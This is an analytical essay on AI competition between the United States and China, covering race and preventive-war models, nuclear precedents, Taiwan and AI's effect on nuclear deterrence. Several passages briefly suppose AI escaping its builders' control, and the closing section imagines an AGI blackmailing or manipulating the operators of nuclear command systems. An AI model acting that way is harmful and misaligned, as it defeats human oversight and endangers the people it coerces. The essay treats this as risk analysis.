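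States' incentives depend largely on how decisive a small lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that state 1 wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance and *m* is decisiveness. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2 and *m* is 1, it wins 55% of the time, so luck matters more than the lead. If *m* is 20, it wins 98% of the time, and a state slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety to catch up.

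When states learn each other's capabilities, both can be more careful if the gap is wide, because the race is nearly settled, but each cuts corners on safety to get ahead if the gap is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added care has the larger effect at low and moderate decisiveness, so disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. At high decisiveness, the corner-cutting has the larger effect, so secrecy is safer.

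Judging by the model, publishing test results probably reduces danger for today's AI, where followers catch up within months. It would probably increase danger if research began to accelerate so fast that a lead of weeks was decisive, because the results would show the United States and China that they were almost level at the most dangerous time.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a lagging state waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is capable and very hostile, it gambles on unsafe technology, and the shared danger falls once it catches up. This is a problem for a policy of keeping China a little behind. Export controls that left China far behind might persuade it to stop racing towards superintelligence, but controls that left it close and resentful could encourage it to take more risks.

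### Is it an arms race?

In an ordinary arms race, two or more states build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "There is no AI arms race." AI is a general technology with mostly civilian uses, and it made up a tiny part of military budgets at the time. Scharre still saw dangers in military competition, including faster warfare and loss of human control. He also feared that governments that believed in a race would rush unsafe systems into use, which he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) was a greater danger to a country than falling behind.

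CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading developers are companies seeking profit, and that nobody agrees how to measure who is ahead. People can pick the figures that suit their case, whether for researchers, research budgets or military systems.

AI spending has grown enormously since 2021, but most of it still comes from companies. America's largest technology companies would probably be building huge computing clusters even if China had no AI industry, because they are also competing with one another for customers. To that extent, Scharre's objection still holds. But Chinese military planners have to prepare for what those clusters could do, whoever paid for them, so private investment can create a security dilemma without any government deciding to start an arms race. The term "arms race" fits autonomous drones in Ukraine and Russia better than frontier models, where commercial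 and military motives are hard to separate.

### What China and the United States are trying to do

American leaders often say they are in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfectly aligned AI, which is how a country reasons when it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

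Chinese official statements put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

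Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that Americans who talk of an AI race misdescribe China. He writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not evidently behave like a country racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies that would profit from one. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

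But public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes, and China has an interest in sounding cooperative while it is behind. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of CNAS says he thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If Stokes is right, Ó hÉigeartaigh's description is becoming less accurate than it was a few years ago.

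Stokes also questions how much either country would gain. AGI would help a country only if it performed particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it could also weaken its owner through misalignment or political upheaval at home. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, such doubts reduce *A* and bring the countries closer to a coordination game.

Stokes's recommendations show how hard it is for a state to act on such doubts. He advises Washington to open talks on AI with China, which became easier after Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. He also advises it to hold an exercise on when to intervene to stop China from building AGI first, and to prepare to steal AGI if China does. Each precaution makes sense for a country that can't be sure of its rival, but a Chinese official who read the list might reasonably conclude that China needed to speed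 up its own work on AGI.

### Did past arms races lead to war?

The best-known evidence that arms races are dangerous comes from Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 disputes that happened during an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

Critics objected that Wallace counted each pair of opposing states in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. A war of three states against three, for example, counts as nine cases. If all six states were arming beforehand, that one war adds nine apparent confirmations that arms races lead to war.

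Paul Diehl's 1983 re-analysis combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data happened without one. The proportion of arms races that ended in war fell from four-fifths to a quarter, mostly because of coding choices. With only 12 build-ups, reclassifying two or three would also change Diehl's result considerably.

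Later work has not settled whether arms races make war more likely, and Emery-Xu and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They cite a 1987 study by Horn, which found that brief periods of rapid arming did not make war more likely, and a 1997 study by Sample. Sample linked most arms races to a higher probability of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Both exceptions could apply to the United States and China. But there have been few nuclear arms races, so the absence of a link in the nuclear cases might reflect luck.

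Even a strong correlation would not show that arming causes war. States that expect to fight buy weapons, so hostility could cause both. These studies also mostly measure how fast states accumulated soldiers, ships and other existing arms. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such buildups from a race to develop a new technology, where the winner might gain power suddenly and the technology itself might cause a disaster. The historical record therefore gives little support to the claim that AI competition will probably end in war, but a race for superintelligence could still be more dangerous than the races in that record.

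### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival and might attack the project. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.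 Tight security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

A winner would still have to control what it had built. AI capability would probably have to jump very quickly for one state to gain a decisive advantage before others caught up. Developers would then have little time to check whether their safety methods still worked, and a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the state that built it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose its democracy in a race meant to protect democracy from China.

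They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, the same kind of coordination game that Abraham and colleagues model. In their example, each country gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that refrains alone gets 0. If *r* is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 1 + *r*. Refraining is better whenever *r* exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%, so with these payoffs even a fairly suspicious government should hold back.

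Another of their examples shows why a government might not refrain from building superintelligence. Suppose American leaders think that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they refrain, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will choose the 10% risk. It would choose restraint only if an agreement or inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The choice therefore depends on whether American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, and Katzke and Futerman assume that it can.

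The argument is strongest against people who hold both assumptions with confidence. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive advantage can favour competition and expect no Chinese attack without contradiction. Governments may also disagree with Katzke and Futerman about the dangers. Leaders who put the risk of losing control at 1% will see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, and will act on that view. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an even worse possibility, a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

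### Loss of control and the case for staying ahead

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that a decisive advantage is certain. States in past arms races risked being overtaken or provoking a war. A race to superintelligence adds the risk that nobody will control the result. This risk would exist without a race, but a race makes it worse because developers have less time to solve alignment and more reason to move staff from safety to capability. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes, and rival governments stop sharing safety research that would protect them both.

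More competitors also mean more chances for a serious misjudgement. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release such a system. How dangerous it would be remains controversial. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI might not succeed in gaining power.

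The usual argument against restraint is that if careful developers stop, a less careful rival will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. A country two years ahead could pause for a year to work on alignment and still be first, but a country two weeks ahead could not. He thought a large lead would also let the United States negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

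The reply is persuasive as an argument against stopping alone. Chinese developers are only months behind, so a one-year American pause would probably give up the lead, even though Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. The reply is less persuasive as an argument for racing, because a three-month lead leaves little time for safety work and a determined effort to extend it might make China race harder.

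Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state leading in AI would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. His plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that would slow down for safety once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such willingness in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

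Sarah Kreps offers a different defence of speed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time may be a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side can tell how close the other is, so getting through it quickly could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on AGI's arrival ending the uncertainty, but Stokes warns that its emergence might be neither sudden nor observable. States could then race ahead and still be in the uncertain period.

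## Attacking now because a rival will be stronger later

A state that fears its rival will reach AGI first can invest more, accept second place or attack. Attacking the United States or China would bring enormous losses, so we need to explain why two governments that both knew this might still fail to reach a deal.

### Why costly wars happen

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 48 to A on average (60% of the remaining 80) and 32 to B. If A took 55 and B took 45 without a war, both would be better off.

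One of Fearon's answers is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. If B wrongly believes that A would win only 30% of the time, B thinks fighting is worth 56, and no division of 100 can give B 56 and A 48. AI could make such mistakes more common, partly because it is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues also point out that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

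Fearon also considered prizes that states can't divide, and commitment problems. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Powell also shows that better information doesn't always prevent war. In 1938 British officials were unsure how much territory Hitler wanted. They became more willing to fight as they learned more, because they realised that they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. A government that discovered how close its rival was to AGI might likewise become more willing to attack.

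### When an attack pays

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 a year. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 next year. If δ is 0.9, owning the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

One of the states is declining. If it fights now, it wins the whole prize forever with probability *p* and pays a cost *c*, so fighting is worth *p*/(1 − δ) − *c*. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to *q*. To persuade it to wait, the rising state can offer at most this year's whole yield, which is 1. Next year the rising state will concede only what its rival could get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would no longer pay. The declining state therefore attacks if

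*p*/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ × max(0, *q*/(1 − δ) − *c*)

The table shows the results if δ is 0.9 and the declining state has a 50% chance of winning now.

| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 45% | 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

In the second case, a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, and both would prefer it to war. But after a year the rising state could stop sharing, because its rival would have only a 10% chance of winning a war. The declining state foresees this and attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

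The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If war costs 2, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of winning will otherwise drop from 50% to below about 42% in a single year. If it fell from 50% to 10% in equal steps over ten years, no single year's loss would be large enough to make war worthwhile. Powell traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and some territorial disputes all to large, rapid shifts in power. AI that takes decades to change economies and armies is therefore much less likely to cause a preventive war than AGI that changes them within a year.

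If war costs 4 or more in this example, the declining state never gains by attacking, however weak it expects to become. Nuclear weapons can raise the expected cost to that level even when retaliation is unlikely. If a nuclear exchange would cost 50, a 4% chance of one raises the expected cost of war from 2 to 4. This assumes that the target's nuclear forces would survive the attack, which advanced AI might make less certain.

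### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the rising state will keep everything it saves by avoiding war, but it might be more generous. In the second case, if war also costs the rising state 2, it could get 7 by fighting next year, so it could leave its rival as much as 3 and be no worse off. Waiting would then be worth 3.7 to the declining state, and peace would hold. Powell's general condition allows for such generosity. Peace becomes impossible when the amount the rising state can get by force grows by more than the two states would save by not fighting. For that to happen in this example, the declining state's chance of winning would have to drop to about 2%. Between 2% and 42%, the outcome depends on how the declining state expects its rival to treat it.

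The model also assumes that the worst result of waiting is getting none of the prize, but leaders who fear conquest may expect something much worse. Suppose they see a 10% chance that waiting will end in subjugation, which they consider as bad as losing 50. Waiting is then worth −3.5, while fighting at a cost of 5 is worth 0. If an attack could remove the danger, attacking would be better than waiting, despite the nuclear risk.

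The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but a real attack might only delay the rival. Owning the whole prize for three years is worth about 2.7, compared with 10 for owning it forever, so a state should accept much smaller losses from a strike that only delays its rival. The model also leaves out allies, domestic politics and the chance to catch up by copying or stealing the rival's technology.

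Powell describes another motive for war that the model omits. If a state must spend 0.4 a year to deter its rival, the total cost is 4 in today's terms, and the state might prefer a war that would end the threat for less. A long AI arms race could create this motive, but is unlikely to do so between states that could destroy each other.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's model can identify dangerous situations but can't predict which will end in an attack.

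### Why a promise about AGI is hard to believe

A state about to reach AGI could promise not to use it against its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could make such a promise believable, and describes two main obstacles. First, AGI might make its owner so powerful that today's penalties for breaking a promise would no longer matter. A trillion-dollar fine would deter almost any government now, but might look trivial to one whose economy was growing explosively. Second, intentions change. A president who made the promise sincerely might leave office before the country had AGI, or might become more aggressive once domination was possible.

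Patell and Guest think the problem is less severe if the rival is uncertain. To fear for its survival, China would have to believe that AGI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to gain one, and that it would use this advantage to destroy China's independence. If Chinese leaders gave the first belief a 50% chance of being true, and each later one a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true, they would see a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. An American promise would only have to make war look worse than waiting, even if some fear remained. If China expected to catch up later, the promise would have to hold only until then.

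### RAND's assessment of the risk

The most direct study of preventive war over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper. RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The paper examines what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued, and sets aside whether AGI is technically near.

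They use four main variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). The first is the expected change in the balance of power, including its size and speed. The second and third are how effective and how costly the available means of prevention are. The fourth is how certain leaders are that they will eventually face war or extreme demands from the rival anyway.

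These variables correspond closely to the model. A larger and faster shift lowers *q*, and nuclear retaliation or a wider war raises *c*. An ineffective strike only delays the rival. A state that expects extreme demands will not expect its rival to be generous. The variables also affect one another. A cyberattack might have a low *c* but be ineffective, while missile strikes on every large data centre might be effective but start a nuclear war.

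Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find preventive war more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The model suggests a reason for this difference. A state without AGI that attacks a rival on the verge of it might have a 50% chance of success. A state that already has AGI might have a 90% chance now but only 50% once its rival catches up. If war causes losses of 5, attacking is worth 4 to the second state and waiting is worth 1, so losses that would deter the first state would not deter the second. The second state would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a state that attacks earlier has to rely on a forecast.

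The American nuclear monopoly is a reason for caution about this finding. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some prominent people argued for using that advantage before the Soviet Union built its own bombs. President Truman rejected preventive war, and the monopoly ended without an attack. But the United States had few bombs then, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A state with an AGI monopoly might be less willing to let it end if it thought it could win with few losses.

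### Why beliefs matter more than capability

Leaders decide whether to attack before they know what a rival's AI will be able to do. Suppose a rival's project would reduce a state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10% if it succeeded, and change nothing if it failed. With a war cost of 2, the state should wait if it thinks the project has a 20% chance of success, because waiting is worth 3.16 and fighting is worth 3. If it thinks the same project has a 30% chance, waiting is worth only 2.89 and it should attack.

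Burdette and Demelash therefore find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting first-mover advantage. A RAND exercise provides some evidence that such beliefs affect people's advice. In its games, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US government after an AGI emerged. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal procedures. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war, so participants may have been bolder than they would be in office.

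Governments may also misread who controls a rival's AI. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's success as part of American state power. A future breakthrough at a private American laboratory could alarm Beijing even if the Pentagon had no access to it.

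Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Without evidence of what superintelligence can do, policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

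A RAND analysis republished in Argentina as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI would do might strengthen the pressure to attack, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a vague and possibly distant danger. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the military advantage of getting AGI first, because armies adapt and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory rare. A leader who accepted this argument would have less reason to attack.

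Clark concludes from RAND's findings that experts who persuade governments that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack. The idea of attacking has already reached policy debate in Washington. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents and hazards, records that CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* suggested such strikes as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. Chinese planners are likely to read the suggestion too, even though it is not government policy.

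### A more worried estimate

Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict. At the high end they place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state might gain weapons that let it subdue rivals in most conflicts but not overcome their nuclear forces, or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that left even nuclear powers at its mercy. They think fear of such a monopoly could lead some governments to take preventive action.

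Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the deterrence argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, which could range from hacking to missile strikes. If China does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

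That figure is the chance that threats or attacks slow American AI, so it doesn't directly contradict RAND's low estimate for war. But Delaney's numbers also imply a 42% chance that China carries out damaging attacks, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. War is most likely in that case, though even then both governments might limit the fighting to avoid nuclear escalation.

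The numbers are personal judgements, and small changes in them matter. The total would be 12.5% if each step had a 50% chance, and 51% if each had an 80% chance. Delaney offers reasons for lower numbers. China may expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models, and many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. AI also improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack. But he thinks China is unlikely to trust the United States to respect Chinese sovereignty, because the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed its interests.

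RAND's conclusion currently seems more plausible for open war, because followers still catch up within months, neither government clearly expects to lose its independence, and both have nuclear weapons. Delaney's estimate would be more relevant if the first two conditions changed.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes show

No state has yet gone to war to stop a rival's AI research, so the closest precedents concern nuclear weapons. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that states have attacked nuclear programmes, or considered doing so, with nearly all the methods likely to be used against AI, including sabotage, assassination and military strikes.

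Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree on much of world politics. Because China is more autocratic, these measures make an American attack on a Chinese AI project easier to imagine than a Chinese attack on an American one.

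Leaders can consider an attack and decide against it, as American leaders did over China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

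China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in 1964, so nuclear deterrence alone does not explain the American decision not to attack. In the model's terms, American officials expected *q* to be only slightly lower than *p*. They might have attacked if they had expected the bomb to give China control of Asia.

In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, so this case is a closer parallel to a confrontation over AI between nuclear-armed states. However, China's forces were far weaker than American or Chinese forces are today.

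Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed the reactor, but Iraq did not give up. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons more seriously and in secret, using methods less vulnerable to bombing. Iraq still had no bomb when its defeat in 1991 brought international inspectors into the country. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq more determined to build one.

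Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The second war had wider causes, but it suggests the two governments did not think the first had ended the danger. A state that attacks a rival's AI programme might similarly have to attack repeatedly, risking escalation each time.

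These cases come from a small and selective record. Historians know most about plans that governments later declassified. We also can't observe how quickly Iraq or Iran would have built a bomb without the attacks.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 could retaliate, but neither had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, by contrast, can destroy each other's cities within hours. An attack on a country with AGI ambitions but no nuclear weapons would be more like the earlier cases, though such a country is unlikely to lead the race.

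A nuclear bomb programme depends on a few specialised facilities and a supply of uranium or plutonium. Frontier AI depends on data centres, which are large and visible, but a developer can copy a trained model to another site in hours. Destroying a data centre would delay the next training run without necessarily removing the model that alarmed the attacker. It may also serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary customers, so attacking it would do wider economic damage than bombing a reactor that was not yet running.

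Governments have known what nuclear weapons do since 1945, and a test explosion gives clear evidence that a state has one. There is no agreed way to tell whether a system is AGI, and rivals could disagree for years about whether it had arrived. This ambiguity could prevent an attack, because leaders would struggle to justify one. It could also lead a fearful government to attack early, since it might not recognise the last moment when attacking was still safe.

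AGI might also offer a state more than a first nuclear bomb does. A new nuclear power usually gains protection from invasion, but not the ability to rule other nuclear powers. Those who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think it could provide both, which would make the motive for attack stronger than in any of the nuclear cases. If they are wrong, leaders could make the mistake American officials avoided in 1964 and start a war over a change in power that never comes.

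### How Taiwan connects territory to AI

AI could also give the United States and China a new reason to fight over Taiwan. China has claimed Taiwan since the Chinese civil war split the two in 1949, and it has never ruled out force. The United States arms Taiwan and leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan is home to TSMC's chip factories, so control of it could also affect which country has more compute.

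Powell discusses a kind of commitment problem in which the disputed asset affects future bargaining power. His examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A state that gives up such an asset becomes weaker in the next dispute, so even a compromise that seems fair today may be dangerous. Taiwan would fit this pattern if its factories determined who reached AGI first, and neither Washington nor Beijing could then treat the island as separate from their AI rivalry.

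Invading Taiwan would probably not give China working chip factories, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers. But China could slow the growth of American compute just by stopping production there. Most of Nvidia's output depends on Taiwan, while Huawei's much smaller output comes mainly from the Chinese mainland. A blockade might therefore appeal to a Chinese government that feared an American AGI but did not want to bomb the United States.

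Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would leave American companies with the compute they already own. It would also hurt China, whose industry depends heavily on imported chips. American export controls weaken this restraint, because the fewer advanced Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

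Nuclear weapons may not prevent such a war. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the prize. China has long cared intensely about Taiwan. If American leaders decide that AI makes the island's factories too important to lose, both sides may accept more risk than before.

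AI might also affect the fighting itself. Fearon warns that if China had AGI first, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. In general, though, he expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. An invasion fleet crossing the strait would be exposed for hours.

A war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI even if AI had not caused the war. Mueller thinks either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Delaney expects attacks on US AI infrastructure to seem less outlandish if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan.

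## Whether AI could make a nuclear first strike possible or tempting

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect that the United States and China will not fight a war over AI. That reason would weaken if AI let either country destroy or block the other's nuclear forces, or if leaders believed that it could.

### Nuclear weapons as a leveller

Nuclear weapons have already narrowed the gap between some weak states and strong ones. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a far smaller economy than any of them. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. North Korea's nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion without such an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make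 Kim Jong Un stop building his own.

Nuclear weapons have this effect because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon, who takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. But in the auction in risk between nuclear powers, determination counts at least as much as strength. Suppose American leaders would accept at most a 2% risk of nuclear war to remove Kim, while Kim would accept 50% to stay in power. Once the risk passes 2%, the United States should back down, however large its army is.

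On this view, even a state that AGI had made ten times as rich could not safely invade a country that could still destroy some of the invader's cities. The ability to retaliate has limits, since North Korea's bombs do not make it rich or let it conquer its neighbours. But AI would have to remove that ability before it could give one nuclear power control over another.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways AI could make a nuclear first strike possible or tempting. It could help a state find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation.

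### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use and navies mainly have to listen for them. Navies must search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and growing commercial traffic is making the oceans noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

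Winter-Levy notes that even if AI could pick out a submarine's faint traces in sensor data, navies could jam the sensors or broadcast recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies could not reach them.

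AI looks more promising for finding missile launchers on trucks. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and countries such as China show their launchers in public parades, which provides images for training a model. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The defender can respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys, or moving its launchers at night or at higher speed. In a crisis, the defender could also disable the satellites watching its launchers, although the other side might take that as the start of a war.

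Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that AI would not make a disarming strike possible, because sensor fusion (combining data from many sensors) is too difficult. RAND's study of future warfare also stressed this difficulty. The number of ways to interpret the data grows extremely fast as the number of objects increases. If a satellite sees ten identical trucks in the morning and ten in the evening, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them. With 20 trucks, there are more than two billion billion.

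Approximate methods that work well enough for ordinary targets are less useful for a nuclear first strike, because the attacker has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and its failures are independent. It would have an 82% chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a small state's arsenal, but only a 5% chance of destroying all 300 in a larger one. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

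AI might therefore threaten North Korea's forces long before it threatened Russia's, and so remove the levelling effect for the weak states that gain most from it. The assumption of independent failures also matters, because if every launcher gave off the same telltale signal, an attacker might find them all, or miss them all if its AI had learned the wrong signal. The attacker could not find out which by rehearsing against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

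### Disabling command networks

An attacker that could not find the weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where missiles can't reach them, but the networks that connect them to the weapons are more vulnerable.

Fearon proposes isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks (air-gapping). Some orders have to travel by radio, but strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. He then considers an AGI that gets around the air gap by blackmailing or manipulating the people who run the system. He says he does not know what a state could do about that, but thinks an AGI with such power over people would cause even worse problems.

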